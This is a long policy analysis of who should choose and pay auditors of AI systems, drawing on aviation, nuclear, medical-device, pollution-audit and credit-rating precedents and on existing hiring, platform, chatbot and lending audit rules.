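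Notified bodies must visit manufacturers at least once a year. At least once every five years, they must also make an unannounced visit and test samples of the product, two duties aimed at frauds like PIP's. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and must disclose earlier refusals, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one. But the manufacturer still chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

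Existing certifiers had to qualify again, and manufacturers needed new certificates even for many devices that had been on sale for years. By October 2022, notified bodies had received more than 8,000 applications under the new rules and issued fewer than 2,000 certificates. Many manufacturers also contributed to the delay by applying late or sending incomplete files. Hospitals risked losing useful devices, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest existing devices and 2028 for most others.

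The table shows who held each power. The aviation column describes the system before the 2020 law, and the device column describes it before the 2017 rules.

| Power | US aircraft | US nuclear plants | EU breast implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the audit | Federal law, before an aircraft enters service | The NRC by law; INPO through membership | EU law, before sale |
| Set the standard | The FAA, though Boeing proposed how to show compliance | The NRC for the legal minimum; INPO for its own higher standard | EU law and technical standards |
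| Choose the auditor | Boeing, for its own unit | The NRC and INPO each choose their own teams | The manufacturer |
| Pay | Boeing for its unit; the government for FAA staff | Operators, through compulsory fees and INPO dues | The manufacturer |
| Obtain evidence | The FAA by law, but it relied on what Boeing submitted | The NRC by law; INPO through membership | The certifier, which rarely used its full rights |
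| Publish | The certificate, but few of the safety analyses | Most NRC reports; INPO's stay confidential | The certificate, but not the audit reports |
| Act on the findings | The FAA, which can refuse a certificate or ground aircraft | The NRC, which can fine or shut down a plant | The certifier can withdraw its certificate; national authorities can stop sales |
| Supervise auditors | A small FAA office | The NRC's inspector general and Congress; the industry supervises INPO | The national authority that designated the certifier |

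The most important failures were that the FAA supervised weakly and had incomplete evidence, the NRC was reluctant to act at Davis-Besse, and PIP's certifier did not look for the evidence the company was hiding. The certifier's failure may have been more likely because PIP chose and paid it, but the PIP case alone cannot prove this.

### What carries over to AI

There are only a few frontier developers, so a government could station inspectors at all of them with far fewer people than the NRC needs for more than 50 sites. These inspectors would need support from specialists, and Stein and colleagues expect that a public body auditing advanced AI directly would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction like the United States. But a regulator that oversees only three or four companies will find it awkward to stop any of them, especially if ministers regard them as national champions.

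Delegation would make use of AI developers' deep knowledge of their own models, but the MAX shows that the staff involved would need to be free to talk to the regulator. Suppose the regulator let members of Marlow's safety team approve its bioweapon safeguards on the government's behalf. An engineer on that team who found the two complete sets of instructions would need to be able to call the regulator without asking her manager first or reporting the conversation afterwards. OpenAI's limits on Apollo Research's contact with staff are uncomfortably similar to Boeing's procedures on this point.

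AI products change much faster than aircraft. Certifying the MAX took about five years, and the regulator still lost track of one piece of software that changed during that time. AI developers can alter a filter or give a model new tools between major releases. The EU's Code of Practice exempts "similarly safe or safer" models from outside testing, an exemption that resembles the American rule for modified aircraft. If Marlow judged that a new web-browsing tool was a minor addition to a model that had already passed, outside testers might never learn that the tool had helped the model fill the gaps in its bioweapon instructions. To prevent this, the regulator would need notice of every significant change and the power to decide for itself which changes are significant.

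An implant has one purpose and an airliner has a few, so regulators can list most of the ways they might fail. A general-purpose model can write software, advise a chemist or run an office, and its users will find uses that neither the developer nor the auditor has considered. A certificate for the whole model would therefore overstate what the auditor had checked unless it named the uses and dangers examined. Nuclear inspectors also have an easier task because a reactor stays in one place, whereas a thief could copy a model's weights and run them in another country.

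Agreed tests are weaker for AI as well. A laboratory could have identified PIP's silicone from a single implant, but nobody sent one. Tern has no equivalent test for Marlow's safeguards. The closest parallel in aviation is the four-second assumption about pilots. It was also a prediction of what people would do, and an experienced regulator got it badly wrong. Surprise visits and sample tests would still be useful at AI companies, particularly for checking that the model on sale is the one the auditor examined.

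INPO's confidential reviews may be hard to copy in AI. Nuclear operators mostly don't compete for the same customers, and an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so each has a strong reason to help the others improve. AI developers might also all suffer after a disaster, but they compete fiercely. Marlow would hesitate to show its training methods to a visiting team from a rival, though it might share information about attacks on its safeguards.

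The shortage of medical device certifiers is a more immediate warning. The EU had dozens of certifiers when it tightened its device rules, and it still had to postpone its deadlines. Far fewer firms can audit a frontier model. If legislators require a certificate before every release and auditors can't keep up, legislators will have to delay the models or relax the requirement, and developers will press hard for them to relax it. The AI Act also relies on notified bodies for some high-risk systems, so the EU could face the same shortage again.

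## Does it matter who picks and pays the auditor?

The PIP scandal alone cannot show whether certifiers become lenient because manufacturers choose and pay them, but economists have studied the question in other industries. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in India and from credit ratings. Auditors and rating agencies reported more favourably when the company they assessed was their customer.

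### What an honest report costs the auditor

Suppose Tern finds the two complete sets of bioweapon instructions a month before Marlow's launch. If Tern reports them, Marlow will hire someone else next time, and Tern will lose future fees worth V. If Tern stays silent, it keeps those fees, but there is a probability p that someone discovers the omission and Tern pays a penalty F. Silence costs Tern pF on average, so Tern gains by it unless pF is greater than V, which means the penalty has to exceed V/p.

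If V is $5 million and the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, the penalty must exceed $100 million. At the same odds, the $745,000 fine that FTX's accountants paid would outweigh only about $37,000 in future fees. Lost clients and damaged reputations add to the penalty, but they may come late. Scholl points out that credit rating agencies could expect any punishment for their conduct before the 2008 financial crisis to be about a decade away. At an interest rate of 7 per cent, a $100 million penalty ten years from now is worth only about $51 million today.

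An auditor also cannot lose more than it has. If Tern's assets and future business are worth $20 million in total, a 5 per cent chance of losing everything outweighs at most $1 million in fees, however large the fine.

This calculation assumes that Tern cares only about money, which is unfair to most AI evaluators. But an auditor can lose more than fees. METR took no payment for its November study of Anthropic, yet one of its staff has described "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. For a nonprofit like METR, V is mostly access to the next model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and AI companies, with no uniform rules to protect the evaluators.

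### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit an annual audit. Many of these factories hire and pay a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

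Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. They randomly placed 233 under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

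- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

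The researchers also had the colleges take readings at a sample of factories under the old rules, but did not use the results to judge the auditors there. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of those factories as within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would cost about 40,000 to carry out in full at a typical textile factory, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

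The new rules made auditors much more truthful, as the table shows. "Just below the limit" means 75 to 100 per cent of it.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more pollution at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the scheme.

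Factories under the new rules also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly by releasing less water pollution. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator used its powers. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70 per cent of cases where a factory exceeded the limit at least tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the excess was less than half the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed factories' conduct mainly where the owners had reason to fear the regulator. They may have less effect in Illinois, where no official can delay a model because of a bad audit.

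We cannot tell from the experiment which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also expect the changes to depend on one another. If factories paid into a pool but still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would still win business. An assigned auditor whose work nobody re-checked could take a bribe or skip the measurements.

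Under the old rules, auditors already had to rotate and could lose their licence, but this had not kept them honest. The threat of losing a licence may have been weak because the regulator had little independent evidence about which reports were false.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300, though they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for instance if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

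Re-checks would be harder to do well in AI because two honest teams of testers can find different faults in the same model, whereas two teams measuring the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar results. A second team could still rerun a sample of Tern's tests on the same version of Marlow's model. This would catch invented results and careless work, but it might miss dangers that Tern had not thought to test for. If re-checks raised the chance of discovery from 5 to 20 per cent, the penalty needed to outweigh $5 million in fees would fall from $100 million to $25 million.

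### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors once paid for ratings of corporate bonds, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its rival S&P did the same in 1974. In the four years between, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

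*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors were paying S&P, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

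That pattern is good evidence that payment influenced the ratings. It does not show that S&P's earlier ratings were more accurate, since an agency that works for investors might be too harsh. The change was also far smaller than the misreporting in Gujarat. AI evaluators with public reputations seem more likely to become more lenient, as S&P did, than to invent results. But evidence about frontier models is often open to interpretation, so an auditor could be slightly too generous many times without lying.

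Larger failures came with the mortgage boom before 2008. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Scholl writes that if one agency refused to give a bundle the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat this mistake. Duflo and colleagues cite research on complex debt securities in which an agency's internal surveillance team made more accurate judgments than the team that dealt with the business side. An audit firm could similarly have staff with no stake in the client review its conclusions before it signs them.

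In 2008, the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for ratings up front. This stopped issuers from withholding the fee when they disliked a rating, but they could still take their next bond to another agency. The same weakness exists in AI contracts that ban payment by result but let the developer decide whether to rehire the evaluator.

Conflicts of interest don't all disappear when investors pay, either. An investor who already owns a company's bonds does not want an agency to downgrade them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) presents preliminary evidence that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduces the bias. An AI audit paid for by Marlow's customers could have a similar problem, because a drug company that has built its research around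 the model would not want a finding that delayed the next version.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that ratings paid for by issuers give the market a stronger and less biased signal than ratings paid for by investors or sponsored by governments. It notes that even among mortgage securities in the financial crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But this means only that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order. The top-rated ones could still have been much riskier than investors believed. A regulator deciding whether to allow an AI model's release needs to know how dangerous the model is, as well as whether it is safer than a rival's.

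### Does competition between auditors help?

Several American proposals would have private organisations compete to certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). Connecticut has created a pilot scheme in which the state may approve up to five of these organisations, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the case for such schemes, that private verifiers understand the technology better than an agency does and that competition will keep improving their standards, but objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers.

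Credit ratings give another reason for doubt. Moody's and S&P long dominated the business, but a smaller agency, Fitch, went from issuing fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch grew at different rates. As Fitch's share of an industry rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings there, and their ratings became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded.

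The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, Becker and Milbourn found that where Fitch had a small market share, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe enough for cautious investors. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else might have both helped it grow and made the ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn tested several possibilities and found that Fitch's growth was unrelated to the demand for debt or to most measures of profit. Companies' accounts also predicted default at least as well where Fitch was strong as elsewhere, so those companies had probably not become harder to judge. These checks make it more plausible that Fitch's growth worsened the ratings, but they don't prove it.

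One explanation they offer is that agencies protect their reputations because they expect to profit from them later. Competition reduces those profits, so an agency has less to lose if investors stop trusting it. Competition would likewise lower Tern's penalty F and make it easier for Marlow to replace Tern. Reputation also works slowly in the bond market, because defaults are rare and may come years after the rating. AI auditors would get even less feedback on their judgments about catastrophic risks. Licensing five auditors and letting Marlow choose among them could therefore produce lower standards than licensing two, unless the regulator checked their work closely.

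### Assignment and pooled funding for AI audits

If state officials assigned auditors, as California's expert panel has suggested, Tern could report a fault without losing Marlow's next audit. This is the most direct remedy for the pressure on auditors. Scholl objects that random assignment also removes the reward for developing better tests, since a skilful firm would get no more work than a mediocre one.

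Auditors in the Gujarat experiment earned more for accuracy. A regulator could similarly reward accurate AI auditors by giving more audits to firms whose results held up when someone else repeated them. However, the regulator would need technical staff to judge whether results had held up, and audit firms might concentrate on tests that are easy to repeat and neglect difficult investigations.

Assignments would probably need to last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to spend time learning about a client, and a frontier developer is an extreme case. There may also be few auditors to choose from. If only two firms can test a model's knowledge of pathogens and one of them advises Marlow, the regulator cannot pick Marlow's auditor at random because only one firm is left.

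Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Anthropic has endorsed this idea, although Anthropic and Accenture fund their own partnership. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions, because Marlow could threaten to leave a voluntary pool after a harsh report. Compulsory fees already pay for nuclear inspectors and for the board that supervises American auditors. The pool would still need managers whom developers could not appoint or dismiss, and it would do little good if developers could still choose which evaluators it paid.

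Charitable funding frees evaluators from depending on fees but may create other ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections between billionaires who invest in AI companies, the charities they fund and the evaluators those charities support. Staff also move between all of these organisations. Bak-Coleman compares this to oil investors paying for a group that monitors oil companies. He is right that these ties could weaken public trust, though his evidence does not show that a donor changed any finding. METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which he cites, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

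### Independence standards for evaluators

In an open letter published on 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum tries to protect evaluators while companies still choose them. Besides its conditions on ownership and payment, the letter says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. It also says that companies should not sue or otherwise punish evaluators for unflattering findings, and that evaluators need funding they can rely on even after such findings. It does not say where this money should come from.

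The signatories also want each company to host several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. If Tern knew that a second firm was testing the same safeguards, staying silent about the two sets of instructions would be riskier, because Tern would have to expect that firm to find them too. But if both firms depended on Marlow for access, they could still be lenient in the same way.

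The letter cites AEF-1, the forum's standard for third-party evaluations, as an example of the terms it recommends that companies and evaluators adopt. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard leaves out ordinary conflicts of interest. It includes a question about whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but none specifically about recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. He cites METR's November study of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the disclosed answer to the question about current employment could still be "No".

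The scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Evaluators could adopt a similar disclosure rule with almost no effort. Barring everyone with a recent connection from taking part would be much more disruptive in a field with so few experts. A narrower ban on negotiating a job during the evaluation, like the one in California's AB 1405, seems reasonable.

AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. An evaluator under a rival's control might judge the company too harshly or pass its secrets to the rival. In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to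 disclose it.

### Rotation and liability

Limiting how long an auditor may serve reduces V, the future fees it can lose. If Marlow pays Tern $1 million a year and Tern expects five more audits, V is $5 million. If Tern must leave after one more audit, V falls to $1 million, and the penalty needed at a 5 per cent chance of discovery falls from $100 million to $20 million.

The Gujarat auditors' three-year limit shows why rotation may not be enough. An auditor with a reputation for leniency can replace one client with another, and there are so few frontier developers that each would soon hear how strict Tern had been. Rotation also wastes what an auditor has learned about a client. Three former chairmen of the SEC supported mandatory rotation when Congress was drafting the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Congress required only individual partners to rotate.

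Making auditors liable to victims would raise the penalty for missing a fault, but a specialist evaluator could not pay the damages from a catastrophe. Heavy liability might also drive small firms out of the market and leave the work to large accounting firms with less expertise in AI. Liability would work better for limited harms, and where victims can prove that the auditor skipped an agreed test.

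### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers proposes that the law require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would then risk its own money if it misjudged a model. Suppose Marlow had to buy $1 billion of cover, and a fault in its filter raised the chance of a full payout by one percentage point a year. An insurer that missed the fault would undercharge Marlow by an average of $10 million a year. This gives the insurer a strong reason to hire a competent auditor, and to raise the premium or refuse cover if the auditor found something serious.

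The best-known precedent is Underwriters Laboratories. Fire insurers backed its founding in Chicago in 1894, when electric lighting was new and bad wiring was causing fires. Its engineers tested electrical products, and insurers and local officials came to rely on its label. Insurers wanted accurate tests because they paid for fire damage. However, manufacturers came to pay for the testing of their own products, so insurers were not the only source of funding.

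Fires were also much easier to insure. They happened often, usually did limited damage and left evidence of their causes, so insurers could learn which products were dangerous and set prices accordingly. Insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes. An insurer whose policy is capped at $1 billion would pay the same amount for an accident that causes $1 billion of damage as for a pandemic that kills millions, so it has no financial reason to treat the pandemic as worse. It will also pay only if a court can hold Marlow responsible, which may be difficult when a criminal used the model to cause the harm.

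Insurance therefore looks more promising for frequent, moderate losses, such as the damage an agent does to a customer's systems, than for the disasters that most worry frontier auditors. Regulators would also have to stop developers from shopping for a careless insurer, as issuers shopped for ratings.

### The case for letting companies choose

Developers know which outsiders have the skills to examine a particular system. A state official might treat two licensed firms as interchangeable when only one knows how to test how much a model helps with pathogens. A developer can also hire its auditor as soon as a model is ready, while an official may need weeks to assign one and resolve objections.

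Trust is another advantage of letting developers choose their auditors. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic gives evaluators it has worked with before more freedom over what they publish. Staff may also speak more openly to an auditor their company invited, so an unfamiliar auditor assigned to the company could have stronger legal rights but get less useful information.

Companies may take an audit less seriously when the law requires it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is done only to satisfy a legal requirement, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. This can happen whoever picks the auditor, but assigning the company an auditor could make it worse if the company sees the auditor as an intruder.

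Reputation can also keep some auditors honest when the companies they audit choose them. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They expect reputation to work better in markets with few auditors, and AI currently has few. But they add that without a regulator, reporting has not been reliably accurate even in very concentrated markets in the United States.

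These advantages are greatest when Marlow wants advice and intends to act on it. They are much weaker when Marlow needs a favourable report before it can release a product, because it has a reason to use its knowledge of the auditors to find a lenient one. A developer can also protect its secrets without choosing its auditor. A regulator could make the final choice, with the developer having the right to object to a particular firm over security or a conflict of interest, as it does when the European Commission appoints experts.

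## Who audits AI used in hiring, online platforms and other high-stakes decisions?

In July 2023, New York City began requiring private audits of AI tools that screen job applicants, more than four years before Illinois's rule for frontier developers takes effect. These audits have to cover more than the model, because a model that is fair in one setting can discriminate in another.

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women who apply for a job, and 530 men and 470 women score above the median. An employer that interviews everyone above the median selects women at 89 per cent of the rate for men. A second employer uses the same tool on the same applicants but interviews only the top 200. If those are 120 men and 80 women, it selects women at 67 per cent of the rate for men. Nobody could learn these rates from the model alone, because they depend on the cut-off each employer chooses.

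The employer (the deployer) and the developer also hold different evidence. The employer knows whom it rejected, while the developer has the weights, the training data and the records of earlier versions. An auditor working for the employer can count the rejections but may be unable to find out what caused them, and one working for the developer can study the model but may have no data on real applicants.

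### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The AI Act lists the uses it treats as high-risk. They include recruitment, creditworthiness checks, life and health insurance, education, biometrics and law enforcement, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts can also count as high-risk. Before selling such a system, the company that builds it (the "provider") must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Article 43 of the Act, as legislators passed it in 2024, determines who does the assessing:

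- **Most listed uses, including hiring and lending:** the provider assesses its own system, without a notified body.
- **Biometrics, such as face recognition:** the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied official European standards or specifications. Otherwise it must hire a notified body.
- **Regulated products:** the provider follows the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body.

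A company can therefore sell a hiring tool in the EU without any outsider having examined it. The Act justifies this limit on outside assessment by noting that outside certifiers had more experience with product safety than with AI, and describes it as suitable for an initial phase.

A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk, even if its use is on the list. It must then document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but legislators kept it, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*. Providers cannot use this exemption for systems that profile people, so many hiring tools will not qualify.

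Self-assessment works better with a detailed standard, but most of the standards are not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the high-risk standards, the one on quality management. If the rest are still missing when the rules apply, makers of biometric systems will need a notified body, which will have to interpret the Act's general requirements itself.

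The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, partly because standards were late. The rules will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to Legal 500. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, which gives providers a reason to launch early.

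After a system goes on sale, national market surveillance authorities can investigate it. Member states had to set up these authorities by 2 August 2026, when their enforcement powers also began, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The authorities can demand a provider's documentation and the data it used to train and test its system. Under *Article 74* of the Act, an authority can also obtain a high-risk system's source code if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess whether the system complies, and has either exhausted the checks it can make with the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient.

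These conditions protect trade secrets but could slow an urgent investigation. The authorities also have little use for this power before December 2027, because the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until then. Even afterwards, the training data may be more useful than the code, because the code shows how a company trained its model but not why the model rejects a particular applicant.

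### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires more outside checking of hiring tools than the EU does. An employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer hires the auditor, posts a summary of the results on its website and tells applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group. This figure, called the impact ratio, was 0.89 for women at the first employer in the example above and 0.67 at the second. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and the city's guidance tells employers they don't have to act on a bad result, according to National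 Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human decisions. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs one, and outsiders cannot tell an employer that is hiding an audit from one that never needed it.

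Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and *Null Compliance* puts the yearly total at no more than $547,500. An audit with a low ratio could help rejected applicants win a lawsuit that costs the employer much more. New York State strengthened applicants' position in December 2025 with a law that expressly allows claims over discriminatory effects, even if the employer did not intend them.

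In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching because the city kept no central register. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, so the auditors were not simply clearing their clients. But one firm that awarded passes had never published a fail, as far as the researchers could tell, and it passed tools even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants.

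Missing information of this kind affected 83 per cent of the audits. If another 300 people applied for the job in the example without stating their sex, and all were women who scored below the median, the women's rate would fall from 470 in 1,000 to 470 in 1,300, and the impact ratio from 0.89 to 0.68. If all were women who scored above the median, the ratio would rise to 1.12. Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the published audits that disclosed how many people had missing information. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, since it assigns every person with missing information to one group. But the figure was still 28 per cent when the researchers divided these people among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants.

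Some of the other faults were legal. Auditors may pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and in some audits the applicants' scores were random numbers. For tools that give scores, the law requires auditors to report only the share of each group that scored above the median. The second employer in the example could therefore publish a ratio of 0.89, even though it interviews women at 67 per cent of the rate for men.

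Auditors also had trouble getting evidence. The city can regulate employers within its borders, but most of them rent their tools from software companies based elsewhere, which it can't regulate. Neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the software company's system or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access and what evidence to collect.

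In December 2025, the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor of public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints to find offenders, but applicants were unlikely to complain if they did not know that a tool had rejected them, and 75 per cent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department.

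The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It has a new commissioner and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). These experts could recalculate a published ratio, but they would still need a way to find employers that have posted nothing.

### Yearly audits of the largest online platforms

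The EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly audit of every online platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks from its algorithms, such as those that choose what users see.

The platform chooses and pays the auditor, within limits set by Article 37 of the Act. An auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, and it may not audit the platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer its questions.

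The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend changes, and the platform has a month to explain how it will make them or why it will not. The platform may remove confidential passages from the published report but must send the complete version to the Commission. Illinois officials, by contrast, are entitled only to the redacted report on a frontier developer. The Commission can also conduct its own investigation of a platform, even after a lenient audit, and fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

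The auditor's hardest task is deciding what counts as compliance. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that American and European laws are often vague about what auditing an AI system means. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to take "reasonable" measures against risks as broad as harm to mental health. An auditor can easily confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment, but it is much harder to judge whether its algorithm recommends too many dieting videos to a 13-year-old.

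### Child safety audits of chatbots

California will require audits of companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. These audits also examine a particular use of AI, since a reply that is harmless to most adults may be dangerous to a lonely child. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, requires operators to assess the risks to minors before they launch or substantially change a chatbot, beginning on 1 July 2027. Operators must also undergo independent audits of their compliance with the law.

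The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). This is a stronger personal deterrent than anything in Illinois's law, but it would not cover an auditor who carelessly missed a fault, because perjury requires a deliberate falsehood.

The Attorney General can obtain an audit report from the operator "for cause" but must keep it confidential, so parents choosing a chatbot may never see it. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue the operator, as can a parent on the child's behalf. An earlier version of the bill required the Attorney General to write rules on auditors' independence and qualifications, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the official summary of the enacted law does not mention such rules. From 2029, these auditors will probably have to join the state's new register, which has its own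 independence rules.

### A bank that screens loans with a general-purpose model

Suppose that in January 2028 Larch, a bank in an EU country, starts using Marlow's general-purpose model to screen loan applications. The model reads each applicant's bank statements and a letter explaining what the loan is for, then gives a score out of 100. Larch rejects anyone who scores below 60.

Before launch, Larch tests the system and finds that it would approve 62 per cent of applicants born in the country and 58 per cent of those born abroad, an impact ratio of 0.94. In March, Marlow replaces the model with a new version that is better at most tasks. By June, the approval rates are 61 and 44 per cent and the ratio has fallen to 0.72, although Larch has not changed its instructions or cut-off. The table shows who has the evidence needed to find out why the ratio fell.

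| Evidence | Larch | Marlow | Financial supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who got a loan and who repaid it | Yes, but it cannot know whether rejected applicants would have repaid | No | On request, from Larch |
| The instructions and the cut-off | Yes | Perhaps the instructions, if it keeps customers' queries | On request, from Larch |
| What changed in March | Only what Marlow tells customers | Yes | Possibly, through the EU's AI Office |
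| Training data and internal bias tests | A summary at most | Yes | Possibly, through the EU's AI Office |
| Complaints about other banks | No | Few, if any | Yes |

Larch would probably count as the provider of the screening system, because it built the system for its own use. So it would carry out the conformity assessment itself. Marlow would have to give Larch documentation on the model's abilities and limits, but would not have to test how the model treats loan applicants.

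When a bank uses AI in its financial services, the national financial supervisor enforces the high-risk rules (Pehlivan, Forg and Valcke, 2024, *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*). The supervisor can demand Larch's records, but the cause may be in Marlow's records. If it cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply whatever the Office considers relevant (2024 text, reproduced by Springlex). The supervisor would need to know enough about the March update to ask for the right documents.

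Each of them could have an honest defence. Larch tested its system before launch and has changed nothing since. Marlow never claimed that its model was suitable for lending, and its general tests may have found no bias. The supervisor saw a satisfactory assessment from January and had no reason to look again until people complained, and rejected applicants rarely complain if they cannot compare themselves with others.

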